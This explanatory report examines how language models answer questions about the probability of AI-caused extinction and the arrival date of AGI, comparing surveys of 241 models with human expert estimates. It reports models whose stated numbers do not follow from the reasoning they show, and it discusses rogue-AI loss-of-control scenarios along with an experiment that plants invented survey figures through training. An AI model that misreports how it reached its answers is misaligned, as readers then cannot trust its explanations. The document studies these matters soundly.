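# Asking language models for the probability of AI catastrophe and the date of AGI

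## The two questions, and how a language model comes to answer them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. People ask these chatbots two questions about the future of AI. The first is how likely AI is to destroy humanity or permanently take away humanity's control of its own future. The second is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. The reply often includes a percentage for the first question and a year for the second.

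Both questions are older than the chatbots. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have answered them in public for years, but they have rarely answered quite the same versions of them.

### What p(doom) refers to

An answer to the first question is usually called p(doom), which is probability notation with "doom" as the event. Axios' news explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines the term as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to the explainer, some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Readers can learn little from a percentage unless they also know which event and deadline it refers to.

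Questions and estimates about AI catastrophe can refer to very different events. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowered people might survive, but they would permanently lose their say over what happens. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has given a 10–25% chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization as a whole, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That event is broader because it includes catastrophes from which civilization could recover. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has estimated the probability that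 AI kills all humans within ten years, which is about as narrow as the event gets and has a short deadline.

"Catastrophe" is the loosest word of all. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers used a far lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Someone could consistently give a high probability under the second definition and a tiny one under the first.

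The AGI question has the same weakness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Grace and colleagues avoided the term and asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2047, but it moved to 2116 when they asked about every occupation instead of every task.

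### The human figures

Writers on p(doom) most readily cite the survey by Grace and colleagues, and its details matter because language models may have learned from them. In October 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each participant received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

The general version, without a deadline, drew 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Kauk (2026), who later put the same question to 241 language models, reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the human answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist can therefore accurately sum up the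 same answers as "5%", "16%" or "nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance".

The other two versions differed by a few words. One added a limit of 100 years. Its median was also 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean as 14.4%. The other replaced "future AI advances" with human inability to control advanced AI systems, and its median was 10%. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together, yet people who work on AI gave it the higher median. No individual contradicted himself, because different people answered the two versions, and a median can easily move from 5% to 10% when respondents favour round numbers.

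Who answers also matters. About 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey, and critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median, 5%. That is a good reply to the charge that activists inflated the result, but it doesn't show that people in general would give the same figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a nearly identical question put to an audience at Harvard University, whose answers averaged 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

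The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cleaner comparison between groups. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, and the participants debated before they settled on final figures.

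Debate did not bring the superforecasters and AI experts to agreement. Grace and colleagues cite median probabilities of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so these results don't show which group to trust.

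Individual researchers' estimates vary even more. Field cites estimates of 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has said 10–20%, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

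### September 2026

Until recently, this argument was confined to specialists. In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post in which Hubinger put that chance at ">10% within the next decade". He considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that could improve themselves.

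General news outlets picked up the exchange within a day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes a less alarmed security researcher, who regards the recent break-ins by AI agents as the kind of security incident that better practice could address. Hubinger's percentage was not extreme compared with those specialists had exchanged for years, but his deadline was short and the audience was larger than before.

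### From the question to a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 100%. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

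This random draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature favours the front-runner, and a high one gives the others a better chance. Take an invented case, in which the reply so far reads "I would put the probability at" and only four continuations are in play:

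| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| 10 | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 15 | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 17% |

The scores are the same in all three columns. At a temperature near zero, this model would write "10" almost every time, and a user who asked it repeatedly would think it was very sure of its answer. At T = 2, the user would see four different answers within a few tries. The 50% in the middle column is the probability that "10" comes next in the text, not the probability that something will happen to humanity.

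Longer numbers take several draws. If a model splits "12.5" into "12", "." and "5", the probability of the whole number is the probability of "12", times that of "." after "12", times that of "5" after "12.". Early draws can also affect whether the model gives a number at all. A refusal is likely after "Nobody can know", and a number is likely after "My best guess", even though the reply may have had a fair chance of opening either way.

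The scores come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. After pretraining, a model given the words "my p(doom) is" will tend to continue with the sort of number that people have written after those words, which is why the human figures matter here. Kauk notes that the survey question and the published answers to it may have been in the models' training data.

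Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good replies, and they have human raters or automated graders score its own replies so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This changes the answer to a question about doom even if no developer considered that question. Rewarding helpful, direct replies can make a plain "10%" more likely, while rewarding caution can favour a survey of expert opinion that gives no figure. Two models that learned from much the same text may therefore reply quite differently, and an outsider who sees only the replies can't easily tell which stage of training caused the difference.

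Many current models also write out their reasoning before the reply. Each token of that reasoning becomes part of the text the model uses to score possible next tokens. If the reasoning includes the median of 5% that AI researchers gave, the model becomes more likely to answer with a figure near 5%, whereas a passage about Hinton would make other figures more likely. Users can often choose how much reasoning the model does, or switch it off.

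Kauk's prompt called for a probability first, then a range, a cause, and a short explanation. With reasoning off, a model that followed this format produced its number before it wrote any of the explanation. The explanation can be sensible, but it is text that fits a number the model had already given, so it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached that number.

A model's training text includes little or nothing from after a certain date, called its training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 has learned nothing of Hubinger's post, though it may have learned about the 2023 survey. It can get information about later events only from the prompt or from a tool such as web search. Consumer chatbots often have such a tool, and their operators usually put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. Kauk used neither tools nor a system prompt, and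 left the sampling settings at their defaults. The same model may well give a different figure in a phone app than in a study of that kind.

A researcher can measure three things about the answer. The stated probability is the number the model writes in its reply. The token probability is the probability the model assigns to a particular next piece of text, such as "10" where the number belongs. The sampled answer distribution is the spread of replies to the same prompt sent many times.

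## What models say about the probability of catastrophe

In March 2024, shortly after Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, members of two online forums posted conversations with them about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They had asked the models how likely a superintelligence was to harm humanity if people did not radically change their priorities. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the models, answered 30–40%. One user regenerated the reply and got the same range with different reasons.

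The users also asked Opus to show how it reached its estimates. In one conversation, Opus multiplied an 80% chance that people build superintelligence, a 60% chance that it does harm if precautions fall short, and a 70% chance that they do fall short, which gives 33.6%. When the user asked whether it really saw a 20% chance that superintelligence would never arrive, Opus raised the first factor to 95%, cut the third to 60%, and got 34.2%. In another conversation, its factors gave a range of 15–27%, which Opus then raised to 30–40% to allow for unknown factors. Unknown factors are a reason to widen a range, but the new range doesn't overlap the old one. It looks as if Opus would have answered 30–40% whatever the factors came to.

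These were a few conversations with one model, and the wording of the question made a high figure more likely, because its premise was that nobody would change course and harm well short of extinction counted. In November 2026, Kauk, a researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, published answers from 241 models.

### How the survey worked

Kauk wanted figures that readers could compare with human estimates, so he or she used the general question from Grace and colleagues' survey word for word. The question covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline.

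The prompt asked for an estimate between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as needed, and then for lower and upper bounds that the model was 90% confident contained the probability. Unlike a 90% interval for next year's rainfall, this interval can't be checked later, because no event will show whether the probability of extinction was really between, say, 3% and 25%. It therefore shows how much doubt a model expresses but can't be scored for accuracy.

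Each model also had to pick the most likely primary cause, supposing that the disaster happened, and justify its judgment in at most 150 words. Kauk took the four possible causes from an overview of catastrophic AI risks that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published in 2023:

- malicious use, in which people deliberately do harm with AI;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them;
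- organizational failures, such as accidents, leaks and a poor safety culture;
- rogue AI, in which people fail to control systems far more intelligent than themselves.

The four causes appeared in random order in each call, so that a bias toward the first item would not favour any one of them.

The models came from OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. Kauk left out duplicates, models built for special purposes such as coding, roleplay or translation, and a few that gave no usable answer or lacked the necessary background data. The remaining 241 came from 33 developers, 17 of them in the United States, 13 in China and three elsewhere. OpenRouter had listed the oldest in May 2023 and the newest two days before the survey.

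On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent the prompt to each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. Of the 241 models, 102 had graded levels of reasoning effort, 70 had only an on/off switch for reasoning, and 69 had a single setting. The 3,330 calls cost about $35 in total.

### Agreement at about 10%

For the main comparison, Kauk averaged the five answers each model gave at its default setting. The researchers' figures come from the 2023 survey.

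| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers have a standard deviation five times that of the models' answers, meaning they typically lie much farther from their mean. Only about a dozen models answered below 3.5%, and only about a dozen answered above 15.8%. Some researchers answered 0% and some answered 100%.

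The comparison makes the models look a little more unanimous than they are. Each researcher answered once, but each model's figure is an average of five answers, which removes some of the scatter. Kauk's figures for variation between runs suggest that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. The researchers' answers would still be about four times as spread out. The researchers also answered three years earlier, before most of these models existed, and nobody knows how they would answer now.

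A bigger problem is that the 241 models' answers are not independent. Models from one developer often share training text and methods, and different developers draw on much of the same public writing. Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than the same agreement among 241 people who answered independently. Kauk makes the same point and does not treat the models' answers as independent judgments.

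Models also agree closely on other questions about risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares human experts' estimates for a ransomware scenario with those of language models playing experts. The models' estimates varied less than the human experts', which the paper attributes to either genuine agreement or a lack of diversity among the simulated experts. A narrow spread may therefore come from how models answer such questions, whatever the danger.

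The models agreed even more closely about the cause. They named rogue AI in 88% of answers, an AI race in 10%, organizational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none. At their default settings, 221 of the 241 models chose rogue AI in most of their runs.

Some of that agreement probably comes from how the question was asked. Respondents had to imagine that humanity had gone extinct or permanently lost its power, and then say why. Of the four options, only rogue AI is mainly about humans losing control to machines, so it most closely matches the second outcome. The prompt also allowed just one choice, so a model that gave rogue AI 40% of the blame and each of the others 20% would have given the same answer as one that blamed rogue AI alone. The 88% therefore does not mean that the models treated the other dangers as negligible.

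### Price, age, country and reasoning

Kauk then looked for features of a model that went with a higher or lower estimate. Expensive models might also be newer, or come from particular companies, so comparing simple averages would mix these effects together. To separate them, Kauk fitted an equation of this form:

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u + v

Here μ is the equation's prediction of the probability a model will state. The x terms are features such as price, release date and reasoning level, and each b measures how much its feature matters. u and v give each developer and each model its own baseline, so that twenty similar models from one company don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

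The odds are μ / (1 − μ), so a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Kauk reports each effect as an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when a feature goes up by one unit. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds don't change.

Price had the clearest effect. A tenfold higher price was associated with an odds ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.43), which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 12.5%. Across the whole price range, the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16.

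Kauk used price as a proxy for capability because developers usually charge more for their more capable models. However, the results for release date weaken the case that capability raises a model's estimate. A model that sold for a dollar per million tokens in late 2026 was far more capable than one at the same price in 2024, so if capability pushed the estimate up, newer models should have given higher estimates than older ones at the same price. Kauk found no clear sign of this (the odds ratio was 1.06 per year, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.22). The interval is consistent with a modest rise, so capability may still play some part. But price is also related to other things, such as a model's size and how much of its training text it can recall, and the survey can't separate their effects from that of capability.

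Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. Kauk split the sample at the median release date, 5 March 2026, and the standard deviation of the best estimates was 5.5 points among the older models and 3.4 among the newer ones. Newer models also gave higher upper bounds, with an odds ratio of 1.21 per year, but their lower bounds showed no clear change.

Chinese models gave higher estimates than American ones, but the evidence for a difference between countries is not strong. The odds ratio was 1.25, enough to move an estimate from 10% to about 12%. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but when Kauk tested all three regions together, the differences in the estimate were not (P = 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The evidence that Chinese models gave higher upper bounds is stronger. Whether a developer had published a model's weights (the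 numbers that training adjusts) made no detectable difference.

The effect of reasoning was easier to isolate, because 168 models answered at two or more reasoning levels and Kauk could compare each model with itself. More reasoning had little effect on the estimate. Relative to medium reasoning, the odds ratio was 1.05 with reasoning off and 1.07 at the maximum, and a joint test of all the levels found no significant effect. But models gave wider intervals when they reasoned more, mostly because the upper bound rose. The average upper bound was 1.5 percentage points lower with reasoning off than at medium, and 2.7 points higher at the maximum. The average lower bound was half a point higher with reasoning off than at medium.

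This result is easier to explain if the models start from a familiar figure and use the extra reasoning to think of ways it could be wrong. If they reached the estimate by working through the problem, longer reasoning would probably change it, just as people who think for an hour about a hard question often move away from their first guess. Kauk did not analyse the reasoning text, so nobody has yet checked whether longer reasoning brings in more scenarios, more published estimates or something else.

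### An echo of human estimates

Kauk considers two explanations for the agreement. The echo reading is that models repeat a kind of average of what people have written about AI risk, which post-training then adjusts. The self-knowledge reading is that recent models draw partly on knowledge of what systems like themselves can do. Both could be partly true, though Kauk thinks an independent judgment is unlikely.

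As evidence for the echo reading, Kauk found that 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "poll", "researcher", "expert" or "forecaster". This measure is crude because it includes explanations that mention only that experts disagree, and misses those that repeat a published figure without naming its source. The explanations were also written after the number, so a mention of experts does not prove that the model used their figures. The lack of such a word in the other 82% does not show that most models worked out the answer for themselves, either.

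The 10% figure is double the researchers' median on the general question, which was 5%. But 10% was their median on the version about losing control of AI, and nearly half of them gave at least 10% on the general question. It is also a round number between the general question's median and its mean. A model trained on all of these figures could easily produce 10%, although no one has traced the answer to particular texts.

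The echo is sometimes visible in models' own explanations. Opper's *About the AI Roundtable* describes a public tool that puts a user's question to many models at once. In a poll, each model answers separately and without a system prompt. In a debate, the models can also read one another's votes and arguments and then change their answers. These exercises are casual, with one answer per model, and are much weaker evidence than Kauk's survey, but the tool publishes the models' explanations in full.

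Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity* records a debate between six models, five of which settled on 10%. Their agreement means little, because they had read each other's arguments and the answer options nearest 10% were 3% and 25%. Four of the five, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5, cited surveys of AI researchers in support of 10%. GLM 5, the one model that held out for 25%, cited the surveys too, but pointed out how much the researchers disagreed.

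In a poll on the same tool, a user asked roughly 50 models for an estimate based on actual reasoning rather than on "parroting" other people's. Opper summarises the result as 10–20%. Some models cited the researchers anyway. Grok 4 gave 10%, with a range of 5–20%, and cited the 2023 survey as finding a median of 10% and a 90% range of about 2–30%. The survey's actual median was 5%, and its answers were far more scattered. Grok 4's estimate could still be an echo of the survey, since it matches the median the model misreported.

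### When the instructions rule out expert estimates

If models get their 10% from published estimates, their answers should change when they are told not to use those estimates. Another poll on Opper's tool comes close to testing this. The user told about 50 models to build a mathematical model of the risk from first principles, invent every input themselves, and use no one else's estimate at any stage. Opper reports a median of 21%. Individual answers included 1% from GPT-5.5 pro, 4% from GLM 5, 56% from Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 64% from DeepSeek V3.2.

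The question covered catastrophes of all kinds as well as extinction, so a higher median than Kauk's is unsurprising. But the poll that warned only against parroting covered the same range of events, and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 10–20% in that poll. The new instructions seem to have made the answers less clustered, as we would expect if the models had been echoing other people's estimates.

Most of the models answered by multiplying several guesses together, which magnifies small differences. Three factors of 50% give a risk of 12.5%, while three of 80% give 51%. Models that differed only mildly about each step could therefore reach very different totals.

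Some of the scatter also comes from models that did not follow their own calculations. Trinity Large Thinking derived a risk of 10.6% and then reported 7%. Grok 4 multiplied its factors to get 7.8% but reported 12%, citing a small extra term for unforeseen events. GPT-5.5 pro gave the lowest of these answers, 1%, after making an arithmetic error. The formula and inputs in its reply give about 24%. As with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, a model's final number may not come from the working it shows.

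A cleaner test would ask the same models about the same event, in the same format, with and without a ban on published estimates, and repeat each version many times. Even then the ban might not work, because a model can follow an instruction not to mention the surveys but can't remove their influence on its parameters.

The polls also suggest that Kauk's results could depend heavily on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose 10% in the debate about the end of humanity. Opper reports that in another exchange on the tool, where the options were ranges of probability, both chose 26–50%, as did GPT-5. The questions differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of wording, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that language models put the risk at 10%. Kauk used one English prompt and one interface, and suggests varying the wording, language and context to test how stable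 the answers are.

Post-training may affect a model's answer as much as the prompt does. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that post-training determines whether a model's probability judgments lean towards good outcomes or bad ones. If so, developers could change the probability of catastrophe a model gives without training it on that subject.

### Self-knowledge, and how to test for it

The self-knowledge reading draws on experiments about much simpler matters. Kauk cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models can to some extent predict which questions they will answer correctly, and Betley and colleagues, who found that models could describe habits they had picked up in training. Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour in simple tasks better than another model can. In Lindsey's experiments, models sometimes detected changes the experimenter had made to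 their internal states, but not reliably.

Kauk suggests that if this ability grows with capability, recent models' estimates might rest partly on what the systems can do. The higher estimates from expensive models and the closer agreement among new ones would be consistent with this, but Kauk adds that neither finding shows it. Newer models may agree because they share more training text, including more published estimates, or because their developers use similar post-training methods.

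The experiments also test something very different from the survey question. A model that can predict its own test scores has information about one existing system. The survey question is about future systems, and the answer depends on what companies, governments and armies do with them. The people who build these models know a great deal about what the models can do and still disagree widely about the risk, so it is hard to see why the same sort of knowledge would lead nearly every model to about 10%.

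Kauk proposes two tests. The simpler one would replace price with measured capability and check whether the models' risk estimates rise with it. Researchers could compare models of different strength from the same developer, or track one model's estimate as it improves during training. A positive result would rule out some explanations based on price, but the models could still be repeating their training text. More capable models memorize more of that text, including the more pessimistic writing on AI risk, so this repetition could also increase with capability.

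The better test is for developers to train two models on the same text, but with all surveys, forecasts and personal p(doom) estimates removed for one of them. If that model's answers were scattered, or clustered far from 10%, this would strongly support the view that models repeat published estimates. If its answers were still about 10%, the published figures could not be the source.

This experiment would be difficult to do well. A filter would have to remove nearly all the estimates from the training data, and they appear in news stories, blog posts, podcasts and jokes. It would still leave the many texts that call the risk small but serious without giving a number, and a model might turn that phrase into 10% on its own. Training a leading model twice would be very expensive, so the experimenters would probably use small models, which are the least likely to have the self-knowledge they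 were looking for.

A cheaper experiment would do the opposite and give an existing model further training on invented news reports of a survey with a median of, say, 40%. Researchers would then ask Kauk's question without mentioning the survey. If the model's answer rose towards 40%, that would show that published figures can set the number, though not that they set the original 10%. It would also show how easily the next widely reported survey could change the models' answers.

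## What models say about when AGI will arrive

Kauk's question about catastrophe had no deadline, but a question about AGI has to involve time. A user can name a year and ask for a probability ("How likely is AGI by the end of 2030?"), or name a probability and ask for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance of AGI?"). Forecasters call these fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. The answers to both are points on the same curve, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date and never falls over time.

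If someone asks a chatbot when AGI will arrive without naming a year or a probability, the year in the reply might be the median, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, or the single most likely year. These can be decades apart, because AGI can't arrive before today but could take a century.

### What the experts' dates refer to

Expert surveys often ask both for the probability of an event by a given year and for the year when it reaches a given probability. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers the first kind of question and others the second, then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. An earlier survey, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews, asked in what year each of 32 AI milestones would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and how likely each was by 2026 and by 2036.

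The framing of a question can shift estimates of AGI's arrival date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND.

Definitions can move the date much further. Grace and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

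Sarma and colleagues report that both medians were much earlier than in the survey a year before. The median for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for occupations from 2164 to 2116. A language model trained on text about both surveys could therefore give any of these four years as the researchers' median forecast.

### Sixteen models in 2024

*AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of models' own answers, though it is now two years old. It took 16 models from a popular ranking in July 2024 and asked each for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The prompt defined AGI as AI that roughly matches people's ability to learn, understand and reason across many kinds of tasks.

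It also listed three feats that would show AGI had arrived: winning a journalism prize under a human pen name, discovering an unexpected cancer treatment with researchers who didn't know they were working with an AI, and running a multinational company for a year at record profit. These conditions depend partly on people. For example, a company would have to put the AI in charge, however capable it was.

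The answers ranged from 3% (Reka-Core) to 47.6%. The study's abstract attributes the highest answer to GPT-4o, but its detailed results list 47.6% for pplx-70b-online, a model with web access, and 45% for GPT-4o. The median was 12.25%, though the abstract reports 12.5%. Thirteen of the 16 models answered 15% or less, including four that answered exactly 15%.

The models' calculations do little to explain why their estimates differ. The prompt supplied a starting probability of 1%, and nine models' answers described updating it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence. Reka-Core's estimate of 3% requires multiplying the odds by about 3, and pplx-70b-online's estimate of 47.6% requires multiplying them by about 90. Both answers named the same method and starting point, so the whole difference came from the strength assigned to the evidence, which Bayes'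 rule does not determine.

In a separate exercise, Davide and colleagues had the 16 models grade their own and one another's answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. The criteria included a clear rationale, rich context and a suitable statistical model, but not whether the probability was right, which nobody could know in 2024. The reliability of 0.79 that they report is an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently the models graded the same answers, not how accurate the forecasts were.

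The study's comparison with human experts is weak as well. The abstract describes the models' estimates as closely aligned with the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027. But the models estimated the chance by 2030, and the survey defined the event differently and did not include a starting figure of 1%. Davide and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the different instructions make a direct comparison inappropriate, and that they use the human figure only for context.

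Researchers have done little to follow this up. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked newer models how likely language models were to lead to AGI, but their aim was to test whether naming an AI company in the prompt would bias the answer. No one yet seems to have surveyed models about AGI on the scale of Kauk's survey about catastrophe.

### The same view as a percentage and as a year

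A 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 makes it sound as if AGI could be close. To see what year the same view might produce, suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in every year in which it has not yet arrived. The probability that it arrives within t years is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

July 2024 to the end of 2030 is 6.5 years, so setting P(6.5) to 12.5% gives a yearly chance of about 2%. P(t) then reaches 50% after almost 34 years, which puts the median around 2058. A model could truthfully report this forecast as "12.5% by 2030" to one user and "around 2058" to another, and the first user might think AGI is more urgent than the second does.

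The same calculation for the lowest and highest answers shows how much a percentage can hide:

| Probability of AGI by the end of 2030 | Implied chance per year | Implied median year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 2172 |
| 12.5% | 2.0% | 2058 |
| 47.6% | 9.5% | 2031 |

A constant yearly chance is an assumption, but it fits the researchers' combined answers surprisingly well. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027. At a constant rate, that implies a median of about 2050, and the survey's median was 2047. For machines doing every occupation, their 10% date was 2037, which implies a median of 2115, and the survey's median was 2116. The rate for every task also implies a probability of about 17% by 2030, so the models in 2024 were, if anything, less confident of early AGI than the researchers.

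The assumption of a constant yearly chance fits individual forecasts less well, because someone who expects AI progress to build on itself will expect the yearly chance to rise. In a poll of 50 models on the AI Roundtable, run by the software vendor Opper, GPT-5.1 answered in both formats at once. It gave AGI a 10% chance by about 2030, 25% by 2033, 50% by 2038, 75% by 2045 and 90% by 2055. At a constant rate, a 10% chance by 2030 would imply a median near 2057, almost twenty years later than GPT-5.1's median of 2038. Its figures imply a chance of about 2% a year until 2030, rising to about 9% a year in the early 2040s.

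Nobody can reliably convert the probability of AGI by a given year into a predicted arrival year, or the reverse, without knowing how that probability changes over time. A user who wants a model's AGI timeline should ask for several dates with a probability for each, as one user's prompt led GPT-5.1 to provide.

### Three models and four polls

The Roundtable polls are useful records of how the same models replied when users gave them different options, but they can't show how a model usually answers.

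In Opper's *When will AGI be achieved?* (2026), six models could choose between 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 years, and all six chose "within 50 years". In Opper's *When do you think AGI will be reached*, four of five models chose "later than 2030" when the other options were single years up to 2030. Opper's *In what year does humanity achieve AGI?* (2026) records a debate in which three of six models settled on 2029. The poll of 50 models asked for a year and an interval around it, with no fixed options. Three models took part in all four exercises.

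| Options | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10, 50, 100 or 1,000 years | Within 50 years | Within 50 years | Within 50 years |
| Each year from 2026 to 2030, later than 2030, never | Later than 2030 | Later than 2030 | 2028 |
| Each year from 2026 to 2030, the 2040s, the 2050s, never | 2029 | 2029 | 2028 |
| No options | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |

"Within 50 years" is consistent with 2029, but the models' explanations are harder to reconcile with that date. Grok 4.1 Fast called ten years "plausible but overly aggressive", and Claude Opus 4.6, which took part in the first three exercises, called it overconfident. In the debate, both models settled on a date about three years away.

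Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave two contradictory answers, "later than 2030" and 2029. The debate's options probably explain part of this. They included nothing between 2030 and the 2040s, so a model that would otherwise have answered 2032 had to choose a date either two years earlier or at least eight years later. But that would favour 2030 over 2029. The first three exercises also didn't define AGI, so a model may have used a demanding definition in one and a looser one in another. Chance may also have played a part, because each reply was a single random sample.

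In the debate, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro argued for 2029 from the start and persuaded Claude Opus 4.6 to move its date from 2030 to 2029. All three supported the date by citing Ray Kurzweil, a futurist well known for predicting AGI in 2029. The majority for 2029 is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the three models did not reach their answers independently.

The 2032 in the last row comes from the strictest definition in the four exercises. To count as AGI, a system had to survive a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, match professionals across fields, and control a robot at least as well as a person controls their body. Robotics was the main reason for delay in many models' answers. According to GPT-5.1, AGI might come earlier without the physical requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast still gave 2032 for this version,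 even though they had rejected every date up to 2030 when AGI was left undefined.

### Models that repeat old forecasts

Opper summarises the 50 answers as AGI by 2038, but individual models gave dates decades apart. The latest dates came mainly from old or small models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in the early days of ChatGPT, answered 2075, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 2060. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-4.1 answered 2042 and GPT-5 answered 2034.5.

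The training cutoff is a likely reason that newer models give earlier dates. A model that finished training in 2021 or 2022 learned from text in which experts commonly forecast AGI by mid-century and a forecast of 2030 seemed eccentric. That text predates forecasters' shift to earlier dates. One exception to the pattern is GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-5 but gave a later date, 2038. Newer models are also more capable, so the cutoff may not be the only reason for their earlier dates.

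The models' explanations provide better evidence. Grok 4 referred to its "knowledge cutoff in 2023" and chose 2035 partly because that agreed with the expert forecasts in its training data. In a 2026 poll, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as examples of current frontier models, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 three years earlier. A more recent cutoff may not fully solve the problem, because people keep writing about any period for years afterwards. Training data that runs to the end of 2025 probably contains much more about the AI of 2023 than about the AI of the last few months of 2025.

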